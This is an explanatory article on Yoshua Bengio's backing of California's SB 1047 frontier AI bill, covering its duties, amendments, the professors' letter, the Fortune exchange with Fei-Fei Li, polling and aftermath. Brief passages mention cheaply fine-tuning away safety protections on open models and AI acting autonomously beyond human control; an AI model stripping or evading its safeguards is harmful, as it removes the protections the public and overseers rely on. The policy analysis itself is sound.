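# Yoshua Bengio's support for California's SB 1047 frontier AI bill

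## What SB 1047 would have required, and Bengio's first endorsement

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and the founder of Mila, a large academic AI institute, shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning, the method behind current AI systems. In 2024 he became one of the best-known supporters of SB 1047, a California bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that would have made developers of the largest AI models test for catastrophic dangers and guard against them. Bengio endorsed the bill when Wiener introduced it in February, signed a letter for it on 7 August with Hinton, the law professor Lawrence Lessig and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and defended it in *Fortune* magazine on 15 August. The legislature passed the bill in late August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

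In September 2023, Senator Scott Wiener introduced a forerunner to SB 1047 called SB 294. It was an "intent bill", which California legislators use to collect comment before they write full legal text. *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, from Wiener's office, describes an outline that already tied its duties to the amount of computing power used to make a model. The outline also included safety testing, liability for foreseeable harm, identity checks on large cloud customers and a public computing cluster called CalCompute. Three advocacy groups sponsored the full bill that followed in February 2024: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California.

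### A developer's duties under the final text

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to "covered models", defined as those whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and more than $100 million of computing at average cloud prices. Spending on salaries and data did not count. A company that fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on new data) with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a computing cost above $10 million, would have created a new covered model and taken on the duties of its developer.

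From 2027, California's Government Operations Agency would have reset the two operation counts every year. It could not have changed the dollar amounts, which would have risen only with inflation. A model that cost $60 million to train would therefore have stayed outside the law, however capable it was.

All the duties were meant to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also included harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human supervision, if the same act by a person would be a serious crime. Other harms of comparable gravity counted too. Harm did not count if the model merely repeated information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

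Before training a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft and tampering, including by sophisticated attackers, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe the tests the developer would run for critical harm, the safeguards it would use, and the conditions under which it would shut the model down, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it. A senior employee had to be responsible for compliance. The developer had to publish the protocol, with redactions to protect trade secrets and public safety, and the state attorney general could demand the full version.

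The bill would also have required the developer to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly, which meant stopping the training run, the model and every copy under the developer's control. The definition did not cover copies that other people had downloaded.

Before releasing the model or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and keep records that would let a third party repeat the tests. The developer also had to take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. The bill forbade release if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. The developer made that judgement without needing an agency's approval, though a court might review it later. In deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care, the court could consider the quality of the protocol, how faithfully the developer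 had followed it, how it compared with similar developers' protocols, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks.

A senior officer would have had to sign a statement of compliance for the attorney general within 30 days of a model's first release and every year after that. From 2026, the developer would also have had to hire an independent auditor each year and publish a redacted version of the audit report. It would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model behaves) or autonomous behaviour that no user had requested, if the incident demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm.

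The whistleblower rules were broader than the rest of the bill. A developer of a covered model could not stop employees from telling the attorney general or the labor commissioner about an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This applied even if the danger came from a model too small to be covered and the company had broken no law. Contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on such risks had the same protection.

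The attorney general would have been the bill's main enforcer, able to sue for an injunction, damages and civil penalties. Civil penalties would have applied to violations from 2026 onwards that caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety. They could have reached 10 percent of the model's training compute cost for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones.

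Suppose a company spent $150 million on computing to train a model with more than 10^26 operations. The bill would have covered the model, and the company would have had to meet all the requirements described above. If it skipped its safeguards and someone died as a result, it could have faced a penalty of up to $15 million for a first violation and $45 million for a repeat, in addition to damages.

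If a start-up then fine-tuned that model for $2 million, it would not have created a covered model, because it had spent less than $10 million, and it would not have had to produce a protocol, audit or statement. The original company's duties would have been less clear, and a court would probably have had to settle them. Many of those duties extended to "covered model derivatives", but, read literally, the bill counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the tuning had cost more than $10 million, so the start-up's version would not have qualified. Yet the original company still had to describe how its testing dealt with later modifications, which the bill defined to include fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards. If the start-up's version had gone on to help cause a disaster, the attorney general could also have argued that the original model had "materially enabled" it.

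### How the text changed during 2024

Some of these provisions were only weeks old when the bill passed. The version of 20 March, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed in *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), would have created a new state entity to oversee the development of powerful models. Another spring version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), relied on a "positive safety determination", a developer's own finding that its model would not have hazardous capabilities. By August the bill no longer included this determination, and on 15 August the Assembly Appropriations Committee passed the bill with further amendments.

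| | February | Early August | After 15 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight body | Frontier Model Division, a new state office | Frontier Model Division, under a five-member board | No division; a nine-member Board of Frontier Models in an existing agency |
| Developer's filing | Certificate under penalty of perjury | Certificate under penalty of perjury | Signed statement to the attorney general, with no perjury clause |
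| Safety standard | Reasonably exclude hazardous capabilities, or follow extra precautions | "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk of critical harm | "Reasonable care" to prevent it |

The same amendments added the $10 million floor for fine-tuning. The new safety standard, "reasonable care", was more familiar because courts apply it in ordinary negligence cases. Bengio's statements therefore refer to different versions of the bill. When he supported it in February and in the letter of 7 August, it would have created a dedicated regulator and allowed criminal prosecution for false certificates. His *Fortune* article appeared on the day the committee removed both provisions.

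The Senate first passed the bill on 21 May, and the Assembly Judiciary Committee approved it on 2 July, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024). The full Assembly passed the amended version on 28 August by 48 votes to 16, according to the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024). The Senate accepted the Assembly's changes the next day by 30 votes to 9. Press releases from Senator Scott Wiener's office differ slightly from the official record. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* gives the Assembly vote as 49 to 15, and *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor* gives the Senate vote as 29 to 9.

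### The February endorsement and the 2023 testimony

Bengio first publicly supported the bill in a short statement in the press release that announced it, *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*. He said that AI systems above a certain level of capability could endanger democracies and public safety, and so needed proper testing and safety measures. He called the bill a practical way to achieve this and "a major step toward the requirements that I've recommended to legislators." In the same release, Hinton praised the bill's balance and asked for "legislation with real teeth". Bengio's remark is easier to check than Hinton's because his recommendations are on record.

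Bengio testified before a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee on 25 July 2023, alongside Russell and Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio (2023) told the senators that human-level AI might be only a few years away, and that nobody could yet show advanced systems to be safe against a loss of human control. He said governments could act on four factors: who has access to powerful systems, whether those systems act as intended, how capable they are, and how much they can do in the world. He wanted binding rules "beyond voluntary guidelines" and listed specific measures.

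Of Bengio's requests, SB 1047 came closest to meeting the one that developers document their work and safety analysis before training, before deployment and continuously afterwards, so that others could audit it. The bill's protocol, test records and annual reviews follow that sequence almost exactly. The bill also adopted his idea of using training compute to identify the systems that need attention. It did not create the register he had proposed for those systems, although the attorney general would have received a redacted protocol before training started. Bengio also called for "liability incentives" in his spoken remarks, which the U.S. Senate Judiciary Committee published in *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), and the bill would have provided some by allowing the attorney general to sue.

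Bengio had asked for independent audits as part of a comprehensive evaluation of potential harm, and SB 1047 only partly matched this. The auditor would have checked whether the company had met its legal duties, while the company itself would have tested the model for danger.

The bill's largest omission was licensing. Bengio wanted to require licences for the companies and people who work with highly capable systems, and to restrict access to the code and weights of the most advanced models to licence holders. Under SB 1047, anyone with enough money could have trained a covered model without asking permission. The bill also left out his proposal to strictly limit or ban highly advanced systems built with risky methods until there was clear evidence of their safety. His example of such a method was reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward. He had also recommended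 labels on AI-generated content and social media accounts tied to verified people, which were outside the scope of a bill about catastrophic harm. No state legislature had the power to create the international treaty he wanted, with a UN agency modelled on the one for nuclear energy.

Two months before Wiener introduced the bill, Bengio had called for stricter controls than it would contain. In his *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, prepared for a Senate forum on 6 December, Bengio (2023) compared powerful AI to a new drug. He argued that regulators should treat a potentially dangerous system as unsafe until its developer had proved otherwise, and that the proof should come before full training. He also wanted the government to be able to stop a project and a regulator to hold an off-switch. SB 1047 left the switch with the developer. The attorney general could have asked a court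 for an injunction, but the state would then have had to make the case against the company, roughly the reverse of drug approval, where the company must make the case. The February text, with its positive safety determination, was somewhat closer to Bengio's position than the bill that passed, but the developer still assessed itself.

"A major step toward" is a fair description of the bill. It would have written into law most of what Bengio had said about documentation and part of what he had said about audits and liability, but it left out nearly everything that would have required developers to obtain permission.

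Cheap fine-tuning was a harder problem for Bengio, who had raised it himself. At the July hearing, in an exchange about election disinformation, he warned that someone could take a published model that had cost $100 million to train and adapt it to a harmful task for very little money. He admitted he did not know how to fix this, but suggested that governments could at least prevent the release of more large models of that kind. In December he cited researchers who had spent a few hundred dollars to strip the safety protections from Llama 2, which Meta had made available for download, and he argued that a regulator should decide whether the most powerful models could be released this way. SB 1047 left that decision to the company, subject to reasonable care. The most bitter dispute over the bill that summer was about how much even this would discourage companies from releasing open-source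 models.

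## The letter of 7 August 2024 with Hinton, Lessig and Russell

With that dispute well under way, Bengio spoke up for the bill again on 7 August. He and three other professors wrote to the people with the most say over whether it became law: Governor Newsom, state Senate leader Mike McGuire and Assembly speaker Robert Rivas. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024), they called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation of this technology" and asked all three to support it.

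Russell teaches computer science at Berkeley. Lessig teaches law at Harvard and founded Creative Commons, whose licences let authors share their work freely. Despite Lessig's background, the signers did not discuss the dispute over open-source models in the letter. Bengio did not address it until a week later, in *Fortune*.

The Senate had passed the bill in May, and it now had to pass the Assembly. That week it went to the Assembly Appropriations Committee's suspense file (CalChamber, 2024), a list of costly bills that the committee decides together at one hearing. Many bills go no further. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill, as did AI researchers from seven University of California campuses, Stanford and the University of Southern California, who had sent their own letter. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, wrote to Wiener on the same day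 as the four professors. She said she rarely commented on state bills but felt obliged to because this one had moved so quickly (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024).

TIME was the first outlet to get the professors' letter. Bengio told the magazine by email that he did not trust companies to deal with the dangers on their own, because they were caught in a "race for market share and profit maximization", so those at the front of the race needed some rules. Lessig added that no place was better suited to go first than California, where so many of the leading AI companies are.

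### The case for precaution

The signers conceded that nobody knew the exact nature or timing of the dangers, but argued that the risks were "probable and significant enough to make safety testing and common-sense precautions necessary" and that some could emerge within years. They were concerned about people using AI to attack infrastructure or develop weapons, and about AI agents, which take significant actions without human direction. They argued that a state had to act because companies had "massive incentives" to take too little care and Congress was too divided to make them take more. They thought the bill required so little that removing its basic measures would be "a historic mistake".

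Most of this depends on the claim that catastrophe is likely enough to plan for, which the signers supported mainly with their own standing as experts. They gave no estimates and cited no tests. Expert standing is weak evidence when the field is so divided. LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, opposed the bill. So did Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor and former Google executive, who complained in KQED's *California's Most Contested AI Bill Is Up for a Vote* that start-ups would be hiring lawyers and auditors to guard against "purely hypothetical risks".

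Investors were blunter. The most prominent was the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which had investments in nearly 100 AI companies. In June, a16z partner Midha (2024) dismissed the safety concerns as "largely science fiction and theoretical" in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*. He thought AI might let criminals work faster and on a larger scale, but with familiar methods such as phishing and disinformation. He wanted the law to pursue the criminals and place "zero liability" on model developers.

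The signers replied that if the risks really were science fiction, companies should not mind being held accountable for preventing them. This argument works for liability, since nobody pays damages for a disaster that never happens, but not for compliance costs. A developer would have had to write the protocol, run the tests and hire the auditor even if all the dangers were imaginary. The signers also replied that it would be irresponsible to be unprepared if the risks did materialise, which is sound but leaves open how likely they are.

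Some academics shared the investors' doubts. In Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?*, the law professor Mark Lemley called the risk of rogue AI "significantly overstated", arguing that people confuse a model's ability to sound intelligent with real intelligence. Eight industry groups and think tanks went further in late August. Their letter to Newsom, R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024), described the harms as "entirely theoretical" because nobody had yet used such a model to cause mass casualties, which was true. The coalition also cited research that language models cannot acquire new skills independently, but that has little bearing on a person who uses one to plan an attack.

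Anthropic gave more specific grounds for concern than the four professors did. *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024) quotes the company as seeing, in its work with biodefence and cyber experts, a trend towards serious misuse "perhaps in as little as 1-3 years". Anthropic would have had to obey the bill and had lobbied to soften it, so it had little reason to exaggerate the danger to help the bill pass.

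### How heavy the burden was

The signers called the bill "remarkably light-touch". They noted that it did not require a license or permission to train or release a model, and that it relied on companies' own assessments of risk. It also did not impose strict liability, which would have made a company pay for a catastrophe even if it had been careful.

The list was accurate, but it left out the new regulator and the perjury clause, which were both still in the bill, and the state's power to seek penalties for careless practices before any harm occurred. A week later the committee limited civil penalties to violations that caused harm or imminently threatened it, a change Anthropic had requested. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) called this the most significant amendment.

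Five days before the professors' letter, a16z (2024) sent Wiener a detailed list of objections, and the perjury clause was among the main ones. The firm's chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy, argued that company officers would have to swear to vague predictions, such as the size of a possible harm, so lawyers would tell them to list every danger they could think of, making the certificates less informative. The fear of prison was exaggerated. Brookings pointed out that perjury in California requires knowingly stating a falsehood, and that convictions are rare. The warning about padded certificates is harder to dismiss, and a16z could cite research on financial reporting in which analysts made worse decisions once disclosures grew too long.

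The two sides also disagreed about whether the bill created any new liability. In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, an open letter of 1 July, Wiener (2024) had argued that anyone harmed by a model could already sue its developer, whatever the model's size, whereas only the attorney general could sue under SB 1047. Ramaswamy answered that software contracts often block negligence claims for purely financial losses, and objected that the bill would regulate developers before they had sold anything. Both had a point, because the bill would have added to developers' legal exposure, but only for the largest models and the gravest harms.

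Whether start-ups would have carried any of this burden depended on the thresholds. The signers wrote that only the largest start-ups could afford training costs above $100 million. Ramaswamy replied that even early-stage AI companies routinely exceeded that figure, but his evidence was that several had raised more than $100 million from investors, not that they had spent that much on computing for a single model. He also counted three existing models above the bill's fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations, but he was counting their original training, and the threshold applied to further training of a model the bill already covered. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, had told TIME in June that no existing system would qualify.

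Ramaswamy's argument about the future was stronger. The computing power used to train leading models was growing about fourfold a year, and the early August text let the new regulator redefine covered models after 2027 with few constraints. The signers did not address either point.

Bengio, Hinton, Lessig and Russell pointed out that large developers had already promised to take many of the bill's safety measures. If so, the bill would have required little more of those companies, which raises the question of why a law was needed. Wiener had answered that voluntary commitments can change when a company gets new leaders or faces stronger competition. A senior safety researcher at a leading AI company made a similar point to The American Prospect, saying that the voluntary approach works until systems come close to human-level AI, when competitive pressure overrides it.

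### Companies leaving, and rules elsewhere

Meta told lawmakers that the bill would "deter AI innovation in California", according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). Midha predicted that most start-ups would have to relocate, which the signers thought absurd. They argued that the bill would apply to every developer doing business in California, wherever it was based, and that no large company would leave the world's fifth-largest economy to avoid safety tests.

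Ramaswamy disputed the legal premise, writing that the text never made doing business in California a condition. He added that courts presume a state's laws apply only within its borders, so a developer could avoid the bill by leaving the state. Wiener thought the bill would work like California's data privacy law, which covers companies based elsewhere, and a court would probably have had to settle the question.

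Ramaswamy cited Tesla's move to Texas as evidence that companies do leave, along with more relevant decisions by Apple and Meta to withhold some AI products from the European Union. Those decisions show that companies may withhold products even from a large market, but both companies stayed in Europe, and Apple's complaint concerned a competition law. Researchers at leading AI companies told The American Prospect that their employers would not change their behaviour to avoid the bill, and one called an exodus "complete nonsense".

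The signers also claimed that SB 1047 was less restrictive than similar rules in Europe and China. They were right about the scope of Europe's rules. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the EU can also designate smaller models. The Act covers a wider range of risks, too, which Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, told Euronews (2024) include structural discrimination as well as mass casualties.

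Yet the R Street coalition wrote, without giving examples, that some of SB 1047's mandates exceeded those of the AI Act. CSIS found that SB 1047 placed duties on computing providers and auditors as well as developers, which gives the claim some support. The signers' comparison therefore holds for the number of models and harms covered, but not for every duty. China's 2023 rules require security assessments for public chatbots and similar services that could influence opinion. Those rules are stricter than SB 1047 about permission, but they largely concern the content the systems produce.

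The signers wrote that sandwich shops and hairdressers face more regulations than AI systems that could pose catastrophic risks, but they gave no count. California had no safety law for frontier models, so the comparison was fair as a remark about rules written for the product. It was less fair if it suggested that AI developers worked outside the law, since they could be sued for negligence, and a16z listed federal crimes that already covered biological weapons and large cyberattacks. The comparison also fits awkwardly with the signers' praise for the bill's light touch. California licenses hairdressers, and regulators approve new drugs and aircraft, which the signers held up as models of safety. SB 1047 would not have required any such approval before an AI model was released.

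The signers especially praised the bill's whistleblower protections, citing employees who had accused some frontier companies of "reckless" development. This was the least disputed part of their case, and neither a16z's letter nor the R Street coalition's objected to it.

### Public confidence and the rival polls

The signers also argued that safety checks would help the industry because the public was losing confidence in AI. In May, David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024) found that 66 percent of likely voters did not trust AI companies to focus adequately on safety, while 25 percent did. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, one of the bill's sponsors, had commissioned the survey.

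Polls on the bill itself disagreed sharply. In July, the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which favours regulation, found majority support (*SB 1047 Survey*, 2024). In August, the California Chamber of Commerce promoted a poll by the firm Bold Decision in which more voters opposed the bill than supported it. The wording of the question, printed in full in *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024), explains that result. Respondents read that "small startup companies" might pay tens of millions of dollars for disobeying "state bureaucrats" and that businesses might leave the state, but they read no argument in favour of the bill. Under the bill, a developer could have faced a first penalty of $10 million only if its model had cost at least $100 million to train, and a small start-up would be unlikely to build such a model. The question's statement that the bill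 would create a new state agency was accurate at the time.

After criticism of its earlier polls, AIPI wrote a new one with Dean Ball, a George Mason University researcher who was sceptical of AI regulation. It published the result in *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*.

| Poll in 2024 | What respondents heard | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Binder Research, May | The proposal, with no opposing arguments | 77% | Not given |
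| AIPI, July | Arguments from both sides | 59% | 20% |
| Rosenblatt, August | Only arguments against | 28% | 46% |
| AIPI, September | Arguments from both sides, worded with Ball | 62% | 25% |

The September poll is the best guide because someone from each side agreed on its wording. It suggests that most Californians would have backed the bill after hearing both sides' arguments, though answers that vary this much with the question cannot have rested on firm opinions. A later question in the same poll named prominent people on each side, including Bengio and Hinton, and 48 percent sided with the supporters and 33 percent with the opponents. None of these results confirms the signers' claim that the law would make people trust AI more.

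### Why a state should act

The signers would have preferred federal rules. They turned to California because Congress was gridlocked and the Supreme Court had just ended "Chevron deference", under which judges accepted a federal agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. Without it, agencies would find it harder to extend old laws to AI.

Many opponents still thought Washington should act. Kohler reports that OpenAI argued the federal government should handle weapons and other national security risks. Lofgren objected that the bill rested on an "underdeveloped science" of AI safety. In its *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the national business lobby, called the requirements premature and said they duplicated federal efforts. Ramaswamy raised a constitutional objection, arguing that the bill would burden commerce between states far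 more than it would benefit California. Courts can strike down a state law on those grounds.

Voters were also divided on this question. In Rosenblatt's survey, 51 percent preferred federal policy and 25 percent preferred state policy. Respondents to the poll that Ball helped write were asked what California should do if Congress remained inactive, and 47 percent wanted the state to lead, while 34 percent wanted only federal rules.

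The signers judged Congress correctly. The Chamber did not want California to duplicate federal efforts, but President Trump revoked one of them, Biden's executive order on AI, in January 2025. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, SB 53, which California passed that September, became the first enforceable American framework for the most advanced systems, at a time when the federal debate had stalled. That record is an answer to the advice to wait for Washington, but it does not settle Ramaswamy's constitutional argument, which no court had to consider for SB 1047.

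### The prediction of a year

In their one dated forecast, the signers wrote that the mistake of removing the bill's basic measures would become "even more evident within a year", when companies released more capable systems. The wording is vague, since people can disagree about what makes a mistake evident. But companies did release such systems, and by August 2025 two leading developers were reporting risks that they had previously ruled out.

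In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than it had applied to any earlier model. The company could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. In July OpenAI took a similar step with ChatGPT agent, which it treated as highly capable in biology. Both companies called these steps precautions, and OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that its agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

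No publicly known misuse of AI in the year after the letter came close to the harms the bill was written to prevent, such as mass casualties or $500 million of damage. In late August 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a criminal had used its coding agent to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them, sometimes demanding more than $500,000. The signers had written only that some catastrophic risks could emerge "within years, rather than decades", and had not predicted a catastrophe within that first year.

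The companies' findings made the danger harder to dismiss as science fiction. They were weaker evidence that California had needed SB 1047, because Anthropic and OpenAI had run the tests and added the safeguards without it. Opponents could fairly say that the voluntary system had worked in both cases, though it depended on the two companies choosing to act on their own results, and in August 2025 no California law required a competitor to do the same.

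## The Fortune op-ed answering Fei-Fei Li

Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who co-directs Stanford's Human-Centered AI Institute, attacked the bill in *Fortune* the day before the four professors sent their letter. Bengio answered her in the same magazine on 15 August.

### Li's objections

In *California's well-intended AI bill will harm the U.S. ecosystem*, Li (2024) predicted that SB 1047 would most harm universities, the public sector and small companies, which already lagged behind the technology giants. She wrote that if someone misused a model, the bill would hold both the culprit and the original developer liable. Developers would become defensive, she argued, because they cannot foresee every use of a model.

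She also objected to the shutdown requirement, which she called a "kill switch". She argued that programmers would hesitate to build on a downloaded model if they feared someone might delete it. She thought universities would suffer too, because students and researchers learn by studying models that others have released. Li conceded that academic models fell below the bill's threshold, but she wanted much more public investment in AI and thought it could push them above it. She also said the bill ignored harms such as bias and deepfakes.

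Neither Li nor *Fortune* told readers that she had a start-up, World Labs. TIME reported the next day that a16z had helped fund it. The company had raised $230 million, according to *Fortune*'s report on the veto (2024). *Fortune* disclosed in a note below Bengio's article that Wiener's office had facilitated the piece, but did not explain how. Only Bengio's readers could therefore take the writer's connection into account.

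### What Bengio answered and what he passed over

In *California’s AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, Bengio (2024) repeated much of the joint letter, including its points about the cost threshold and gridlock in Congress. He also argued that turning voluntary commitments into law would "level the competitive playing field", presumably because a company that kept its promises would no longer be at a disadvantage to one that broke them.

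On liability, Bengio replied that cars, electrical appliances and houses all have to meet safety rules. That defends regulation in general, but Li had made a specific claim about misuse. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus answered it more directly in an open letter, *Dear Fei-Fei*. He pointed out that the bill did not require developers to predict every use, only to take reasonable precautions against a short list of extreme harms. The bill's text supports him, since a developer that had taken reasonable care would not have broken that duty merely because someone later used its model in an attack.

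Bengio said almost nothing about universities. He wrote that the $100 million threshold would protect start-ups and smaller companies, but Li had already accepted that academic models fell below it. Neither of them mentioned a partial answer in the bill, which defined developers as individuals, companies and other nongovernmental organisations. A government laboratory would therefore probably have been exempt, although a private university such as Stanford would not.

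The other was CalCompute, the proposed public computing cluster. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, wrote in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that the University of California would now house it, to support academic and open-source researchers. But the CalCompute provisions would have taken effect only if the legislature funded them.

Li had called for a "moonshot mentality", meaning a national push on AI education, research and development. Bengio said he deeply agreed, but he used the phrase to argue for safety protocols and did not address her request for investment. He also wrote that he and Li would both prefer federal safety rules. Li had asked for "uniform and well-reasoned rules" but had not said that the federal government should write them. Bengio did not respond to her complaint about bias and deepfakes, and his main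 example of harm from an open-source model ended up supporting her complaint.

### Why release cannot be undone

Bengio called himself a lifelong supporter of open source, but he did not think it was good in all circumstances. He argued that a company has to judge a model's danger before publishing the weights, because it cannot recall the copies other people then have. If the company instead runs the model on its own computers, it can add a filter or withdraw the model when something goes wrong.

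His example was an open-source model that people were using on a massive scale to make child sexual abuse images, against the developer's terms of use. He did not name the model, but he probably meant Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that Runway created with funding from Stability AI. IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) describes it as particularly implicated in such material.

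A case study in Partnership on AI's *Synthetic Media Framework* (2024) describes one method, in which offenders fine-tune open-source models on existing abuse images to generate new images of the same children. The study calls Stable Diffusion 1.5's developers "well intentioned", which fits Bengio's argument because their intentions did not prevent the abuse.

Two weeks after his article, Runway removed the model from Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Runway called this a planned retirement of research models it no longer maintained, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. The removal made the model harder to find but did not affect the copies people already had.

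The example shows why release is irreversible, but SB 1047 would not have prevented the harm. No existing model met the bill's thresholds, as Heim had noted, and abuse images would probably not have been severe enough to count as critical harm. Bengio's example was also much like the deepfakes that Li accused the bill of ignoring.

Andrew Ng wanted lawmakers to deal with this kind of harm directly. In TIME's *The Problem With California's AI Bill* (2024), he praised the US Senate for passing a bill against non-consensual deepfake pornography. Such a law can punish offenders but cannot recall the model, and Bengio feared the same problem with much more capable systems.

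### The shutdown exemption

Bengio wrote that developers would have to be able to shut down only the models under their control, an exception designed to let open-source developers comply. Li had described the shutdown requirement as if it had no such limit, but her reading was more defensible than Bengio's reply suggested. Brookings explains that an amendment of 20 June had limited the requirement to copies the developer controlled, but the same definition still mentioned "a covered model" without that limit. The final amendments added it. Bengio's account therefore fits the bill that passed better than the version that was current when Li wrote.

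Neither writer discussed another shutdown duty in the bill. It would have required operators of large computing clusters to be able to cut off a customer's models if the customer used enough computing power to train a covered model. Few of the students and small developers Li had in mind would have used that much computing power.

### Whether liability would stop companies releasing models

The deeper objection, which the exemption did not address, was that liability for other people's misuse would discourage companies from releasing open-source models at all. LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had posted in July that the bill would essentially kill open-source AI, as Fortune (2024) reported. Ng compared a model to an electric motor, which can drive a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. The motor's maker cannot guarantee that nobody will use it in a bomb, so Ng wanted the law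 to regulate the uses of AI rather than the underlying technology.

The objection is more convincing when applied to the bill's actual wording. *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024), a critique of the June draft, distinguishes between releasing a model (making its weights and code available) and deploying it in a product. The final text applied the same standard, no unreasonable risk of critical harm, to both. A company that keeps its weights private can meet that standard partly by monitoring users and blocking dangerous requests, but one that publishes them has to assume that some people will remove the safeguards. Brookings notes that committed individuals could do this to leading open-source models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. The only reasonable precaution for a dangerous model might therefore be to keep its weights private.

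The developer would also have had to guess how a court would later judge its decision. Ng, writing about an earlier draft in *California’s Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, imagined a company that released a model with safeguards it sincerely thought reasonable. Years later, after opinion had shifted, a prosecutor might persuade a jury that they weren't. The final text gave courts factors for judging reasonable care, but these reduced the uncertainty only somewhat.

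The bill also required developers to take reasonable care that others could trace a model's actions back to it. An article in Tech Policy Press called this inconsistent with open release, because people run downloaded models privately, and likened it to asking a paper company to monitor what its customers write. The bill required attribution only "to the extent reasonably possible", so a court might have asked little of an open-source developer. But the law professor Mark Lemley told Stanford Law School that compliance would remain a significant burden for such developers despite the changes Wiener had made for them.

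Li's argument about universities also concerns open models. Very few companies could afford to train a covered model and then give it away. In July Meta had released Llama 3.1, whose largest version was the most powerful open-source model yet, and Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* noted how useful such models were to start-ups and academic researchers. The bill placed no duties on those researchers, but they would have had few substitutes if Meta had decided that releasing a successor was too risky. Ng added that outside researchers use open models to find security flaws, so fewer releases could also make AI less safe. Bengio did not answer this argument.

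Supporters responded to the fear of liability. Calvin said a developer would be liable only if its model had "materially enabled" the harm. If the attacker could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch, the developer would not be liable. That weakens Ng's comparison with an ordinary motor, which gives a bomb-maker little he could not get elsewhere. Brookings noted that existing negligence law already required developers to take reasonable care, so the bill would have discouraged release only where it went further than that law.

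Wiener's other concessions gave less help to the companies that publish models. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) reports that he cited the $10 million threshold for fine-tuning as a response to the open-source community. That threshold protected people who modified a covered model, but the model's original developer still had to assess the risk of publishing it.

Bengio accepted part of the critics' case, writing that compliance would "not be a trivial box-checking exercise" for open-source models much more advanced than those of 2024. That is hard to reconcile with his description of the requirements as light, unless he meant that they would be light for most models and demanding for a dangerous one that nobody could withdraw after release. On that reading, discouraging some releases was part of the bill's purpose, and the disagreement is about whether models would soon be dangerous enough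 to justify doing so.

LeCun thought not, writing in September that many of the bill's supporters had a "distorted view" of what AI would soon be able to do, according to VentureBeat. Dean Ball, the sceptical researcher who later helped to word the September poll, was less certain. In Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended*, he allowed that models might become too dangerous to publish, and that a company such as Meta might then publish one anyway, despite the risk to its reputation. He treated both as possibilities rather than forecasts.

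Bengio's article did little to persuade anyone who doubted the danger. He mentioned "foreseeable risks" but never described the weapons or cyberattacks that the bill was meant to prevent. He had discussed the danger at more length three days earlier, when he and Wiener appeared on Sam Harris's podcast. In that episode, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Harris, 2024), the three discussed the assumptions that lead people to discount the danger of an AI arms race, a subject the op-ed did not cover.

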